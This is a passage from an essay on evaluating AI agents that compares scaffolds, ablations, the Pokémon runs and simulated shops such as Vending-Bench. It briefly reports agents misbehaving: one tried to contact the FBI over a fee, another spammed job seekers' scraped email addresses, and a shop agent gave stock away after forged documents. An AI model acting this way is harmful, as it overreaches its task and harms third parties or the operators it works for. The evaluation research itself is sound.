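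Scaffold effects differed between models by far more than chance would explain. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. On the easier questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold shrank from 25 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7, but on the harder questions the gaps for the same models were 26, 22 and 28 points. Starace concludes that a score from one scaffold is an estimate conditional on that scaffold.

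The conclusion is sound, but the 28-point figure probably overstates the gap. A fault at Anthropic's end stopped some attempts in the two more structured scaffolds, and the figure excludes those attempts. The fault occurred when a web page fetch failed, so the excluded attempts may have involved harder questions. Counting them as failures cuts the gap for Opus to 14 points, which probably understates it. ReAct also had different tools from the other two scaffolds, so any comparison with it mixes the effect of the loop with the effect of the tools.

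### One scaffold for all, or each model in its own

Few organisations can afford to run every new model under every scaffold, so the usual choice is between one shared scaffold for all models and each model's native scaffold. Supporters of each option call the other unfair.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* mostly used shared scaffolds, running 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000. Earlier results were hard to compare because only two of the nine benchmarks had results for four or more of these models in the same scaffold. A shared scaffold removes one obvious source of confounding, as well as the advantage that native scaffolds give to models with larger engineering teams. Starace points out that even a neutral evaluator can create this kind of advantage, because METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models it tested and less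 on the others.

The case for native scaffolds is that a shared one may suit some models better than others. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* itself found this on Online Mind2Web, where Claude models did better in a scaffold called BrowserUse and OpenAI's models did better in one called SeeAct. Using either scaffold for every model would have favoured one company's models.

The most striking example comes from CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. The leaderboard's standard scaffold for it was CORE-Agent. In *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the team reports what happened when the same models ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's native scaffold:

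| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | about 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Replacing Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5 lowers the score by nine points in CORE-Agent and raises it by about 36 points, to 78%, in Claude Code. Correcting grading errors and removing an impossible task later raised the 78% to 95%. The scaffold didn't cause that later increase, so the fair comparison for Opus 4.5 is 42% in CORE-Agent with 78% in Claude Code.

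*Agent Evaluation Reliability* found that scaffolds agreed more closely on CORE-Bench than on any other benchmark in the leaderboard. Evidently, scaffolds can agree well across 34 models of very different strength and still disagree about how two of them compare.

The team offers two possible explanations. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. Sonnet 4 also gained 14 points, so tuning of the 4.5 models can't explain all of the gains. Running another company's strongest model in Claude Code would help test the tuning explanation, and running Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent without the detailed instructions would test the other.

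The leaderboard's team had assumed that models and scaffolds were independent enough for one scaffold to serve every model. It now thinks this assumption may no longer hold and is considering scaffolds matched to particular models. The problem may well grow, because only a model's developer can train it to work with their own scaffold.

Native scaffolds are not always best, however. *MedicalHarness* includes one model in its own developer's scaffold, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B in Codex. It did better in Anthropic's Claude Code on all four kinds of task, with 80% against 68% on the long records and 26% against zero on the hospital websites. (In Codex it used very few tokens on the websites, which suggests that it gave up almost at once.)

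For a claim about a product, the native scaffold is the right choice. For a claim about models, every model should run under the same scaffolds, including any native ones that can run other companies' models. The experimenter can then report each model's average and best scores across the scaffolds. The best score is closer to what the model can do, but luck usually raises it somewhat, so it should be confirmed with fresh runs.

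### A grid in live markets

All these grids used fixed tasks that every pairing of model and scaffold could attempt. Qian and colleagues instead ran a grid in live markets, with the four trading scaffolds and five models described earlier. Each pairing made one decision a day on each of the four assets for two months. The researchers conclude that the scaffold matters more than the model, and the returns seem at first to support this.

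But those returns include HedgeFundAgent, the design that earned exactly the same with every model. Its volatility and largest loss were identical too. Qian and colleagues credit its structure, in which sixteen specialised helpers report to two managers and so even out differences between models. That could make the results similar. For them to be identical over two months, the models must have made practically the same decision every day, and it seems more likely that a fixed rule or a fault overrode them. Leaving this scaffold out changes the shares considerably:

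| Asset | Scaffold, all four | Model, all four | Scaffold, without HedgeFundAgent | Model, without HedgeFundAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 71% | 4% | 51% | 10% |
| BioMarin | 83% | 7% | 33% | 36% |
| Bitcoin | 34% | 28% | 18% | 46% |
| Ether | 86% | 1% | 27% | 6% |
| Average | 68% | 10% | 32% | 25% |

The scaffold's lead nearly disappears, and on two of the four assets the model has the larger share. The remaining 43% is a mixture of interaction and luck, which can't be separated with only one account per pairing.

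Luck could easily explain much of it. Wang found that two replays of the same model with different random seeds ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) reports that models can make drastically different trades from one run to the next, even with settings meant to remove randomness, and describes single live runs as unreliable for this reason.

Qian and colleagues could have fixed this part of the problem cheaply by running several copies of each pairing at once, since the accounts were simulated. Wang's figure implies a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. With that much random variation, a two-by-two grid would need seven accounts per pairing, 28 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of five points between two models. The result would still apply only to those two months.

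Running more agents doesn't help compare the effects of model and scaffold if every agent uses the same model. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* describes 3,505 accounts that traded real money for 21 days, and reports that the software layer around the model determines how the agents behave. Because every account used Qwen3-235B, the results can show that instructions and rules matter, but not whether they matter more than the choice of model.

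### What a grid of shops would need

Zhang and colleagues recommend at least two models and two scaffolds. For a shop, this means four combinations, and each must run for at least two months to distinguish an interaction between model and scaffold from luck. If each of these eight shop-months costs $150 in model calls and $500 for a person to restock the shelves and check purchases, the smallest useful grid costs $5,200.

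It would detect only very large effects. If luck again gives monthly profit a standard deviation of $300, these are the numbers needed for an 80% chance of detecting each effect in the invented shop:

| Effect | Size | Months per combination | Total months | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold, averaged over both models | $325 | 7 | 28 | $18,200 |
| Model, averaged over both scaffolds | $275 | 10 | 40 | $26,000 |
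| Interaction | $250 | 46 | 184 | $119,600 |

The average effects of the model and the scaffold take fewer months to measure together, because every month of data counts towards both. Testing them in separate experiments would take about twice as many months. The interaction is harder to measure because it is a difference between two differences, so it is affected by random variation in all four combinations. Measuring it takes four times as many months as measuring an average effect of the same size. With four sites running at once, 184 months of data would take almost four years to collect, and both models would be out of date by then.

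Benchmarks avoid much of this cost because every pairing attempts the same tasks, so a hard task lowers all the scores together. A shop can't serve the same month twice. The closest substitute is to rotate the combinations through several sites. With four sites that don't share customers, the schedule could look like this, where each entry names what is new:

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
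|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | Neither | Model | Both | Scaffold |
| Site 2 | Model | Scaffold | Neither | Both |
| Site 3 | Scaffold | Both | Model | Neither |
| Site 4 | Both | Neither | Scaffold | Model |

Each combination visits every site once and appears once in every month, so an office with generous customers or a slow December affects all four equally. Each also follows each of the others exactly once, which spreads the effects of leftover stock and customers' habits evenly. The 16 shop-months would cost $10,400 and would be enough to detect an average effect of about $420, or a somewhat smaller one if the sites and months differ a lot. They would provide little information about the interaction.

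Running every model under every scaffold is far more practical for open-world tasks with a short, cheap core. At CRUX #1's $25 a run, ten runs of each pairing of two models and two scaffolds would cost about $1,000. Each model would get 20 runs, slightly more than the 17 per arm needed in the example of human help.

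## Removing one part of the scaffold at a time

A grid can show that one scaffold outperforms another, but each scaffold combines memory, planning, tools and checks. To learn which of these to keep, an owner has to ablate them one at a time.

Each result applies only to the system tested. A notes file might help an agent a lot if it otherwise forgets everything overnight, but not at all if its customer records already hold the same facts.

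### Three switches in a medical agent

Besides its grid of finished scaffolds, *MedicalHarness* includes a small scaffold built for ablations. One switch turns off the summaries that the model writes of its older history when its context fills up. Another removes the written plan that the model otherwise sees on every turn. The last hides the task's tools behind a search function, so that the model must look a tool up and then call it indirectly. Two models attempted all 107 tasks three times with everything on and three times with each part off. These are the results for the two kinds of task where the switches mattered most, with changes in percentage points:

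| | Qwen3.6, hospital websites | GPT-OSS, hospital websites | Qwen3.6, long records | GPT-OSS, long records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on | 44% | 18% | 88% | 72% |
| No summaries | −39 | −17 | −12 | +6 |
| No plan | 0 | −18 | −4 | −1 |
| Tools hidden | 0 | −15 | −14 | −6 |

Only the changes of 12 points or more are statistically significant. On the websites, removing the plan lowered GPT-OSS's score by 18 points but apparently had no effect on Qwen3.6's, so even a clean ablation on one model doesn't reliably predict the result on another.

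The logs show that Qwen3.6 never exceeded its input limit on the websites with summaries on, but did so in 67 of 72 attempts without them, which ended those runs. Removing the plan cut GPT-OSS's median website attempt from 176.5 turns to 63, so the plan probably helped by keeping the model working longer.

In the logs for the hidden tools, the models usually found the right tool by searching, then called it by name, which the interface rejected. Qwen3.6 did this in 95 of 96 attempts at the clinical calculations and used three times as many tokens for the same score. The ablation therefore mostly measured the effect of an awkward way of calling tools rather than the effect of hiding them. A search function that let the model call whatever it found might have made little difference. Removing a part often means replacing it with something else, and the result depends on the replacement.

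Scores alone can also miss an effect. On the calculations, removing the plan lowered Qwen3.6's score by only two points, but attempts that produced no valid answer rose from 24 to 47 out of 96. On the clinical data workflows, which agents rarely completed, removing summaries hardly changed the success rate but reduced the share of correct items the agents found, by 29 points for Qwen3.6 and 16 for GPT-OSS. Open-world tasks with rare successes need a similar measure of partial progress.

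### Parts that rarely run

Summaries mattered this much partly because the experiment capped each request at 65,536 tokens. In the finished scaffolds, which used the models' full context windows, only 2–5% of attempts involved summarising. Three of those scaffolds also offered the models "skills", but no model used one.

If a part runs in a share *p* of attempts, removing it can't change the success rate by more than *p*. *MedicalHarness* derives a limit on how clearly an ablation could detect such a part. Rearranged, it gives the number of paired runs needed for an 80% chance of detection:

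*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

Testing the removal of a part takes about 149 pairs of runs if the part is used 5% of the time, and 384 if it is used 2% of the time. Both figures assume the best case, in which every use turns a failure into a success and nothing else varies. Few open-world experiments will have that many runs, so it makes sense to count how often a part is used before removing it.

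Reading the logs can also correct a misleading result. One experiment added a reminder to the Hermes scaffold for agents that had not filed an answer, and GPT-OSS's score on the long records fell from 65% to 52%, a difference of three tasks out of 23. But the reminder led to only four more filed answers, all wrong, so it changed no scores. The drop arose by chance, in attempts that had already gone differently before any reminder appeared.

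### Better information or stricter acceptance

A plan adds information but also makes the prompt longer, so an ablation that deletes it changes both. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* separates the two effects in simulated retail customer service. One arm received a plan written for the task, and another received the same number of words in the same format, taken from the shop's policy and shuffled. Over 265 matched pairs of runs, the success rate was 7.2 percentage points higher with the plan than with the shuffled text, with a 90% interval from 1.2 to 13.4. The shuffled text did about as well as no extra text, so it probably didn't exaggerate the plan's benefit by distracting the agent.

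The gain was 13 points on complex tasks and 2 on simple ones, but this is still rather weak evidence. A 95% interval would be about a fifth wider and would just reach zero, and dropping either of the two models that gained most also makes the result uncertain. The plans were apparently written by hand, and there is no record of what information their author had, so some of the gain may come from human help that an intervention log would not record.

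The same study tested a verifier, which reads the end of the conversation and decides whether to accept the result. It runs after the work is over, so it can't raise the success rate or reverse a mistaken refund. It rejected 83 of 137 wrong results and 16 of 92 correct ones. This cut the share of all runs that ended in an accepted wrong result from 57% to 21%, for less than a cent per run. Measuring only the success rate would have shown no effect from the verifier.

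Comparing the plan with the verifier requires a price for mistakes. The study values an addition as

value = *V* × extra successes + *L* × wrong results avoided − extra cost

where *V* is the worth of a success and *L* is the loss from accepting a wrong result. "Extra successes" and "wrong results avoided" are changes in rates per run. These are the values per run on tasks that change an order or an account, averaged over successes worth $1, $5 and $20:

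| Added to a minimal scaffold | Mistake costs $2 | Mistake costs $200 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | $1.97 | $35.13 |
| Verifier | $1.53 | $97.31 |
| Plan, verifier, memory, repair and tool control | $0.55 | $99.20 |

By these figures, the verifier becomes better value than the plan once a mistake costs more than about $3.40. The true threshold is probably nearer $5, because the verifier's arm happened to have more successes, which the verifier can't have caused. The full set avoided only slightly more wrong results than the verifier alone, at twelve times the extra cost. None of the figures account for holding back correct work, which in a real shop would annoy customers or take up a person's time.

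### Removing, replacing and improving

When a scaffold divides the work among several agents, the measured contribution of each agent depends heavily on what the experimenter does to it. In *Agents That Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied teams of four to six agents on four benchmarks. They removed agents, replaced an agent's GPT-5.4 with the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, or gave an agent a prompt that an automatic optimiser had improved. They mostly report Shapley values, like those for the invented shop.

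Removing an agent lowered success in 91% of cases. Replacing its model changed success by a median of 1.2 percentage points in either direction and helped in 46% of cases, roughly what one would expect if most replacements made no real difference. In teams with an orchestrator, which assigns the work and assembles the answer, removing the orchestrator lowered success by 16 to 34 points, while replacing its model changed success by between −4 and +3 points. These teams needed an orchestrator, but a weaker model could fill the role.

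The clearest case is the coder in a programming team. In two of the four team structures, removing it lowered the score by 62 and 64 points, but giving it a better prompt raised the score by only two or three. The coder was the only agent allowed to write the solution, so without it there was no program to grade. The large drop therefore shows that the team needs a coder, but not how much a better coder would help.

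Lu and colleagues also tested whether removing agents is a good way to choose which one to improve. When they improved the prompt of the agent whose removal hurt performance most, teams averaged 44.2% success. When they tried each improved prompt separately and kept the most useful one, teams averaged 48.0%, and the search used 12% fewer tokens. Someone with the budget to improve only one part should therefore choose it by testing the possible improvements.

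### The Pokémon runs

The best-known long runs in which operators kept changing the scaffold are attempts to finish a Pokémon game, which takes a language model hundreds of hours. In early 2025 Claude and Gemini were playing nearly identical versions on public streams. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, a forum post from that spring, compares their set-ups:

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
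|---|---|---|
| Operator | David Hershey of Anthropic | Joel Zhang, an independent developer |
| View of the game | Screenshot with a grid of coordinates | Screenshot with more detailed text labels |
| Map | None | Text map of the areas explored so far |
| Finding a route | Tool that walks to a chosen point on the screen | Another copy of Gemini that works out paths, added in April |
| Actions so far | About 215,000 | About 68,000 |

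Gemini had got nearly twice as far as Claude with a third of the actions. Both models read the screen badly, so the labels and the text map were a substantial advantage. The post suggests that Claude arguably had the better route-finding tool, but a reader replied that Gemini's was better because it could plan across the whole explored map. It seems nobody tested this by running each model without its tool. The closest evidence is that Gemini got through one maze after Zhang gave it the route-finder.

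Gemini finished the game in May 2025, but this does not show that it was the better player, because Zhang had been changing the scaffold during the run and had told Gemini to talk to one character twice to get around a bug. On his page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), Zhang asks people not to treat the stream as a benchmark. Luck also mattered. Gemini once failed a section because its bag was too full to accept an item it needed.

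Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), gives 813 hours for that run and 406.5 hours for a later one with the finished scaffold. These figures don't show that the scaffold halved the time, because the later run also used a newer version of the model and there was only one run of each kind.

Claude's scaffold changed as well. Levine quotes a list of changes for Opus 4.5, including one that stopped the navigation tool from walking Claude onto tiles that spin the player around. Opus 4.7 had further changes when it finished the game in 2026. Someone asked under *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* whether earlier models would do better with them, and the reply was that nobody knows for certain. One observer thought a new zoom tool had mattered little because Claude hardly used it at the critical points. *MedicalHarness* made the same check on usage much more formally.

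Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026), in *The PokeAgent Challenge*, gave every model the same scaffold and shortened the task. Five models played Pokémon Emerald as far as the first major opponent, which takes an average person about 82 minutes. Gemini 3 Flash was fastest, averaging about 2 hours 24 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes. This comparison is much fairer, but the times still partly depend on how fast each model responds, because the game keeps running while the model generates its response. In the related competition, the team that finished in the fewest steps came fifth by time.

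Without a scaffold, models completed effectively none of the task. Removing the whole scaffold takes away perception, memory, planning and action tools together, so the result shows that the models needed some of these but not which. It also can't rank the models, because they all score about zero. Very basic scaffolds have a similar problem. When a tester gave one to models from three companies, they all struggled to leave the first room.

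By 2026 a model could play Pokémon without most of the scaffold. *I replicated the vision only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* reports Anthropic's announcement that Claude Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed from the screen image with a minimal scaffold, while earlier Claude models had struggled even with extra tools. Although the scaffolds differed, this is good evidence that the newer model was better, because the earlier models had more help and still did worse. The comparison would be misleading only if the extra tools hurt the earlier models, which is possible. Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* describes an earlier Claude that deleted all its notes on a cave because it wrongly believed it had left.

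The replication suggests that Fable 5 relied on what it remembered about the game. It wrote down where to go and whom to talk to, and the game gave it the relevant item only 141 turns later. That knowledge may have substituted for a map and a notes file, but a model would know much less about a particular shop.

### Why long runs are harder

The simplest obstacle is time. According to an estimate in the forum post, a proper comparison would need at least ten full games and take perhaps a year. Four other problems would remain even with unlimited money.

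Removing one part of a scaffold may have no effect because another part does the same job. In the OpenClaw scaffold with a reduced context window, turning off summaries cut Qwen3.6's score on long records from 62% to 44%. Turning them off in Hermes made no difference, because Hermes trims old history when there is no summary. Lu and colleagues had a team with two identical agents for email and customer lookups, and the second added nothing. Removing only one of them would make the role look worthless. Removing both together, as well as each separately, avoids this mistake.

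Some parts of a scaffold affect results only late in a run. Suppose an agent notes in its first week that a supplier rejects orders under $200, and doesn't use that supplier again until week six. A month-long ablation of the notes file would show no effect. Researchers can avoid the wait by starting both arms with a mature notes file and emptying it in one of them.

**Removing a component can also change token use and context length.** On the hospital websites, Qwen3.6 used only about 30% as many tokens without summaries as with them, because most attempts failed early. The tokens used per success rose from roughly 14 million to 36 million. Deleting a long notes file also leaves the model with less to read, which may help it. Replacing the file with irrelevant text of the same length, as in the planning experiment, separates the effect of losing the notes from the effect of having less to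 read.

After operators have spent months adjusting a system around a supervisor agent, the shopkeeper agent's prompt may include an instruction to ask the supervisor about every discount. If they then remove the supervisor, the shopkeeper waits for replies that never come, which makes the supervisor look more valuable than it is. Operators should therefore tune the reduced system too, with the same time limit as the full system. They should then freeze both versions and make any emergency repair to both.

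Lu and colleagues tested whether a model could replace ablation runs by reading the logs of agents in a crafting game and predicting what would have happened without a part. The model's predictions were wrong in 30–52% of cases, mostly because it predicted success where the reduced team failed. A stronger model was no better.

### An order for a shop

Consider a shop whose agent has a supervisor, like the one in Project Vend, along with customer records and a notes file. A sensible order starts with the parts that are easiest to switch and whose effects fade fastest:

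| Step | What to change | How to assign it | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | No assignment | How often the agent uses each part, and what it does next |
| 2 | Supervisor's power to block decisions | Random weeks, for 12 weeks | Sales below cost, refunds, profit |
| 3 | Customer records | Random half of returning customers, during the same 12 weeks | Broken promises, repeated discounts |
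| 4 | Notes file | Random four-week blocks, for 16 weeks | Duplicate orders, repeated mistakes |
| 5 | Notes and records together | One further block | The same mistakes as in steps 3 and 4 |

Step 1 takes almost no effort and may make some of the other steps unnecessary. If the supervisor approved every request last month, its power to block decisions can't have mattered, though its advice might have.

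In the weeks without blocking, the supervisor should still record its decisions where the shopkeeper can't see them. The owner can then list the sales it would have stopped and check whether they lost money. If removing the blocking does harm, the next arm to try is a fixed rule, such as refusing any discount above 10%, which may work as well as a second agent.

Customer records are one of the first parts to test because the owner can assign them by customer, which gives far more independent units than assigning them by week. Suppose the agent breaks an earlier promise to 20% of returning customers when it lacks their records and to 5% when it has them. Detecting that difference takes about 73 customers in each arm, by the formula used for CRUX #1. Profit would be a poor measure here because detecting an effect of the same practical importance would take years.

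The notes file comes late because its effects last longest. The owner should save a copy before each block without it and restore the copy afterwards. Four blocks allow only six assignments, so the profit figures will be weak evidence. The owner will learn more from reading each mistake and checking whether the missing notes would have prevented it. Step 5 matters most if steps 3 and 4 both find nothing, because the notes and the records may contain the same promises.

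The whole sequence takes about eight months with one model and frozen prompts. An owner who expects to change models sooner could stop after the first 12 weeks, which cover the supervisor and the records.

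## Simulated copies and replays

Most of those eight months would be spent waiting for customers. With simulated customers, a shop can go through months of trading in an afternoon. Every arm can start with the same cash and the same demand, with no carryover from earlier discounts. An experimenter can also run twenty copies at once without them competing for buyers.

### A shop made of equations and emails

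Vending-Bench is the best-known simulated shop. Backlund and Petersson start every run with $500, a machine with twelve slots and a daily fee of $2. The agent emails wholesalers, and GPT-4o writes their replies, using facts about the real companies from a search engine. GPT-4o also sets three numbers for each product: a reference price, its usual daily sales, and a price elasticity, which is how strongly sales respond to price. In its simplest form, the calculation of a day's sales is

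sales = usual sales × (1 + elasticity × (price − reference price) ÷ reference price)

The software then adjusts for the weekday, month, weather and variety of products, adds random noise, and limits sales to the stock in the machine.

For example, a drink might cost the agent $1, have a reference price of $2 and usually sell ten a day. With an elasticity of −1.5, raising the price to $2.50 cuts average sales to 6.25 and daily profit from $10 to $9.38. With an elasticity of −3, sales fall to 2.5 and profit to $3.75. A model that charges high prices will look slightly worse or much worse depending on a number that GPT-4o made up. But the experimenter can rerun the test with other elasticities to see whether the models' ranking changes, which is impossible with real customers.

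The simulation controls only some of what an agent encounters. Suppliers' replies depend on what the agent wrote. Agents also search the live internet for wholesalers, so two models tested six months apart may find different companies.

The second version, described on Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* page, lasts a simulated year and scores agents only on their final bank balance. Some suppliers now overcharge or try bait-and-switch offers, deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The table combines the page's September 2026 leaderboard with newer results from two sources. The newer results for Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 come from 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report from November, and the rest come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Each Andon Labs figure is an average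 of five or six runs.

| Model | Average final balance | Published spread |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | ± $1,074 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | ± $2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | ± $1,181 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | ± $1,338 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | |

How reliable the ranking is depends on what the ± stands for. If it is the standard deviation of five runs, the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5 is about four standard errors and almost certainly real. If it is a standard error, the gap is only 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual significance threshold. On either reading, the $245 gap between Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 is too small to show which is better.

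Simulation makes it affordable to settle such questions. The top ten models on the September leaderboard typically have spreads of about $1,300. If those are standard deviations, the formula used for the invented shop shows that detecting a difference of $1,000 would take 27 runs per model. A run costs $104 in model calls with GPT-6 Sol and $476 with Opus 5.5, so 27 runs of each would cost about $15,700, which is expensive for a benchmark. The same comparison in real shops would take 54 years of trading in total.

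Repeated runs also show how much a model's results vary, so an office that saw only one run could misjudge the model. In the first version of Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average net worth but increased its net worth in only three of five runs, while o3-mini did so in four. In its shortest run, Sonnet tried to restock before its orders had arrived, decided that the business had failed and tried to close it. When it was still charged the $2 daily fee, it tried to contact the FBI.

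Backlund and Petersson used the runs to check whether these breakdowns happened because the model's context window had filled up, and found no clear link. This is weak evidence against the same explanation for the failures in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom, although the models were different and no simulated customer sent 140 messages, as one person in the newsroom did.

A simulation can measure interference between agents by running the same models alone and then together. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530 over four games, 27% less than it made alone. Grok 4.7's average fell 25% to $7,930, and Opus 5.5's fell 12% to $8,094. Opus 5.5 may cope better with competition, or the other two may have lost more because they earned more alone. Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 finished within $200 of each other, which is too close to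 rank them after four games.

### How simulated shops compare with real ones

Anthropic presented Project Vend as the logical next step after Vending-Bench. The simulation had made the prospects look too good, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a good average profit in it, while the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost money in the office. The most likely reason is that many of the office losses came through conversation, whereas the first Vending-Bench modeled customers with an equation, so they couldn't ask for discounts. Agents in both settings acted on things that were not true, so that problem had already appeared in simulation.

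These are the main things the simulation leaves out:

| In a real shop | In Vending-Bench | What a comparison can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Customers haggle, lie and share tricks | A formula decides what they buy, though version 2 adds refund demands | Losses from giving in to pressure |
| Customers remember how the shop treated them | The sales formula takes no account of past treatment | Goodwill, and habits such as asking for discounts |
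| The owner has to attract customers | The machine already has a location and passers-by | Skill at advertising or choosing a business |
| People restock the shelves and check purchases | A helper agent with its own tools does the physical work | Help from operators, and their mistakes |

The simulation's most important omission may be the work of attracting customers. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents think up businesses and run them with real money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 for each business and no human help. All 15 lost money, and together they made 12 sales. Fable 5.2 had ended its simulated year with $9,628, but it lost an average of $203 per real business.

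Seventy-seven hours is a short time, and many simulated agents are probably also below their starting balance after three days, because they have to buy stock before they can sell it. The ranking is also weak evidence of business skill. GPT-6.2 Astra came first after selling nothing and spending little on advertising, and its average loss of $89 was still a worse result than an agent would have had by doing nothing.

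Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an earlier test with a similar result. Seven models each received $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible, and none had any revenue after 72 hours. Grok 4.5 had collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. The same model finished the year on Vending-Bench 2 with $3,887. Both real tests suggest that a good simulated balance shows an agent can manage stock and suppliers once demand exists, but is weak evidence that it can create demand.

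Checking whether the simulation ranks models correctly would require several models to run both simulated shops and comparable real ones. Andon Labs had the beginnings of this in 2025. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven real machines, six models, more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales. But with about as many machines as models, a model may have sold well only because its machine was in a good location.

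Comparing models in several simulations is a cheaper check. *AutoVend* (2026) lists other simulations that cover a supermarket, single online shops and groups of up to four online stores with a shared warehouse. If one model beats another in all of these, the reason is unlikely to be a quirk of GPT-4o's price elasticities. The simulations may still share flaws, such as customers who are easier to please than real ones.

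### Changing the other side of the market

Vending-Bench experiments mostly vary the model. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), an open-source simulation from Microsoft, experimenters can also keep the model fixed and vary the market. Agents acting for consumers and agents acting for businesses search for each other, ask questions, sometimes negotiate, and complete purchases. *Magentic Marketplace* studies how well agents do for their users and how easily agents can manipulate one another.

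Because the consumers and businesses are simulated, the experimenter knows what each purchase is worth to the buyer. Suppose a buyer values a meal at $20 and its agent pays $14, for a gain of $6. If the best available restaurant would have given a gain of $9, the agent captured two-thirds of the possible gain. Project Deal could not make this calculation for its real traders, because nobody knows exactly what a second-hand snowboard is worth to each colleague.

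The experimenter can then change one rule at a time. For example, buyers might see three search results in one arm and thirty in the other, or only one arm might include sellers who invent good reviews. If both arms use the same model and the same consumers, any difference beyond chance comes from the rule. The experimenter could also run the all-Haiku market that Project Deal lacked. However, the agents on the other side are also language models, so the results may depend on which model they use. A buyer that does well against polite simulated sellers may also do badly against someone who tries to deceive it, such as a journalist with forged documents.

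### Saved copies of the web

For tasks that consist of reading, an experimenter can copy the real environment instead of inventing one. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UniACE*, put seven existing benchmarks into one shared scaffold. For tasks that need the web, they can replace live pages with saved snapshots. Two benchmarks appear in three settings, with these scores in percent:

| | Original scaffold, live web | Shared scaffold, live web | Shared scaffold, snapshots |
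|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, Qwen3-30B | 22.5 | 24.5 | 59.0 |
| Web search, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.0 | 71.0 | 78.5 |
| Research, Llama 3.1 70B | 80.8 | 26.3 | 33.3 |
| Research, GPT-4o mini | 84.1 | 30.6 | 68.3 |

Changing the scaffold (first column to second) raised the web-search scores by 2 and 12 points but lowered the research scores by about 54. Changing the environment (second column to third) raised every score, by between 7 and 38 points. Judging from the logs, scores were probably lower in the second column because some live pages had disappeared, some sites blocked the software and returned nothing useful, and others filled the model's context with advertisements.

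Neither step isolates a single cause. The original scores are the ones the benchmarks had already reported, so the web probably changed along with the scaffold. Zhu and colleagues warn that the snapshot gains are not causal estimates of how much an unstable web hurts agents. They built the snapshots from the benchmarks' official reference sources and checked them by hand, which removed the broken pages but also most of the irrelevant ones, so the search became easier as well as more reliable. Qwen3-30B averaged 4.3 steps in both settings but read only 17,000 tokens with the snapshots, compared with 127,000 on the live web.

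A better snapshot would save everything that live searches return, including junk, and serve the same results to every model. The grid also lacks a cell for the original scaffold with snapshots. Without it, readers cannot tell whether a scaffold that copes well with broken pages loses its advantage when no pages are broken.

The environment also affected how the models compared. On the research tasks, GPT-4o mini led Llama by 4 points on the live web and by 35 with snapshots. On web search, Gemini's lead shrank from 46.5 points to 19.5. Anyone claiming that one model is much better at research therefore needs to specify whether the models searched the live web or snapshots.

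Snapshots work much better for testing an agent that does research than one that runs a shop, because a snapshot can preserve a price list for the agent to read but can't reproduce a supplier who answers emails or runs out of stock.

### Rerunning one decision

A real run can be turned into a controlled experiment afterwards. Suppose the operator of the newsroom shop saved everything in the model's context when the forged board papers arrived. An experimenter could restore that context, sample the model's next action 100 times, and count how often it makes everything free. They could then add a second arm by deleting the forged papers and sampling another 100 actions, and a third by giving the original context to a different model.

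If the agent gives everything away in 80 of 100 samples with the papers and 10 of 100 without them, the papers raise the chance by 70 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 60 to 80. The experiment needs no customers and only 200 model calls. It isolates the effect of one message in one real situation, which would be very hard to do by rerunning the whole shop.

It shows much less about profit. The average profit from that point on is

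Σ P(decision | context, model) × average profit after that decision

where the sum runs over the possible decisions. A replay estimates the first factor. The second depends on what people do next, and the journalists who met a refusal might have given up or forged a better document. An experimenter can continue the replay with simulated journalists, but then the result is only as good as the simulation. One way to check it is to have the simulation predict how the real people responded to the decision that the agent actually made.

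The choice of moments to replay can also mislead. Suppose an agent gives stock away in one in ten conversations of a certain kind, and the experimenter replays only the conversations where it did. The same agent will refuse in about 90% of the replays. A new model that also refuses 90% of the time is no better, though it seems to have corrected nine mistakes out of ten. The experimenter should therefore replay the original model too, for comparison, and include moments when the agent acted well.

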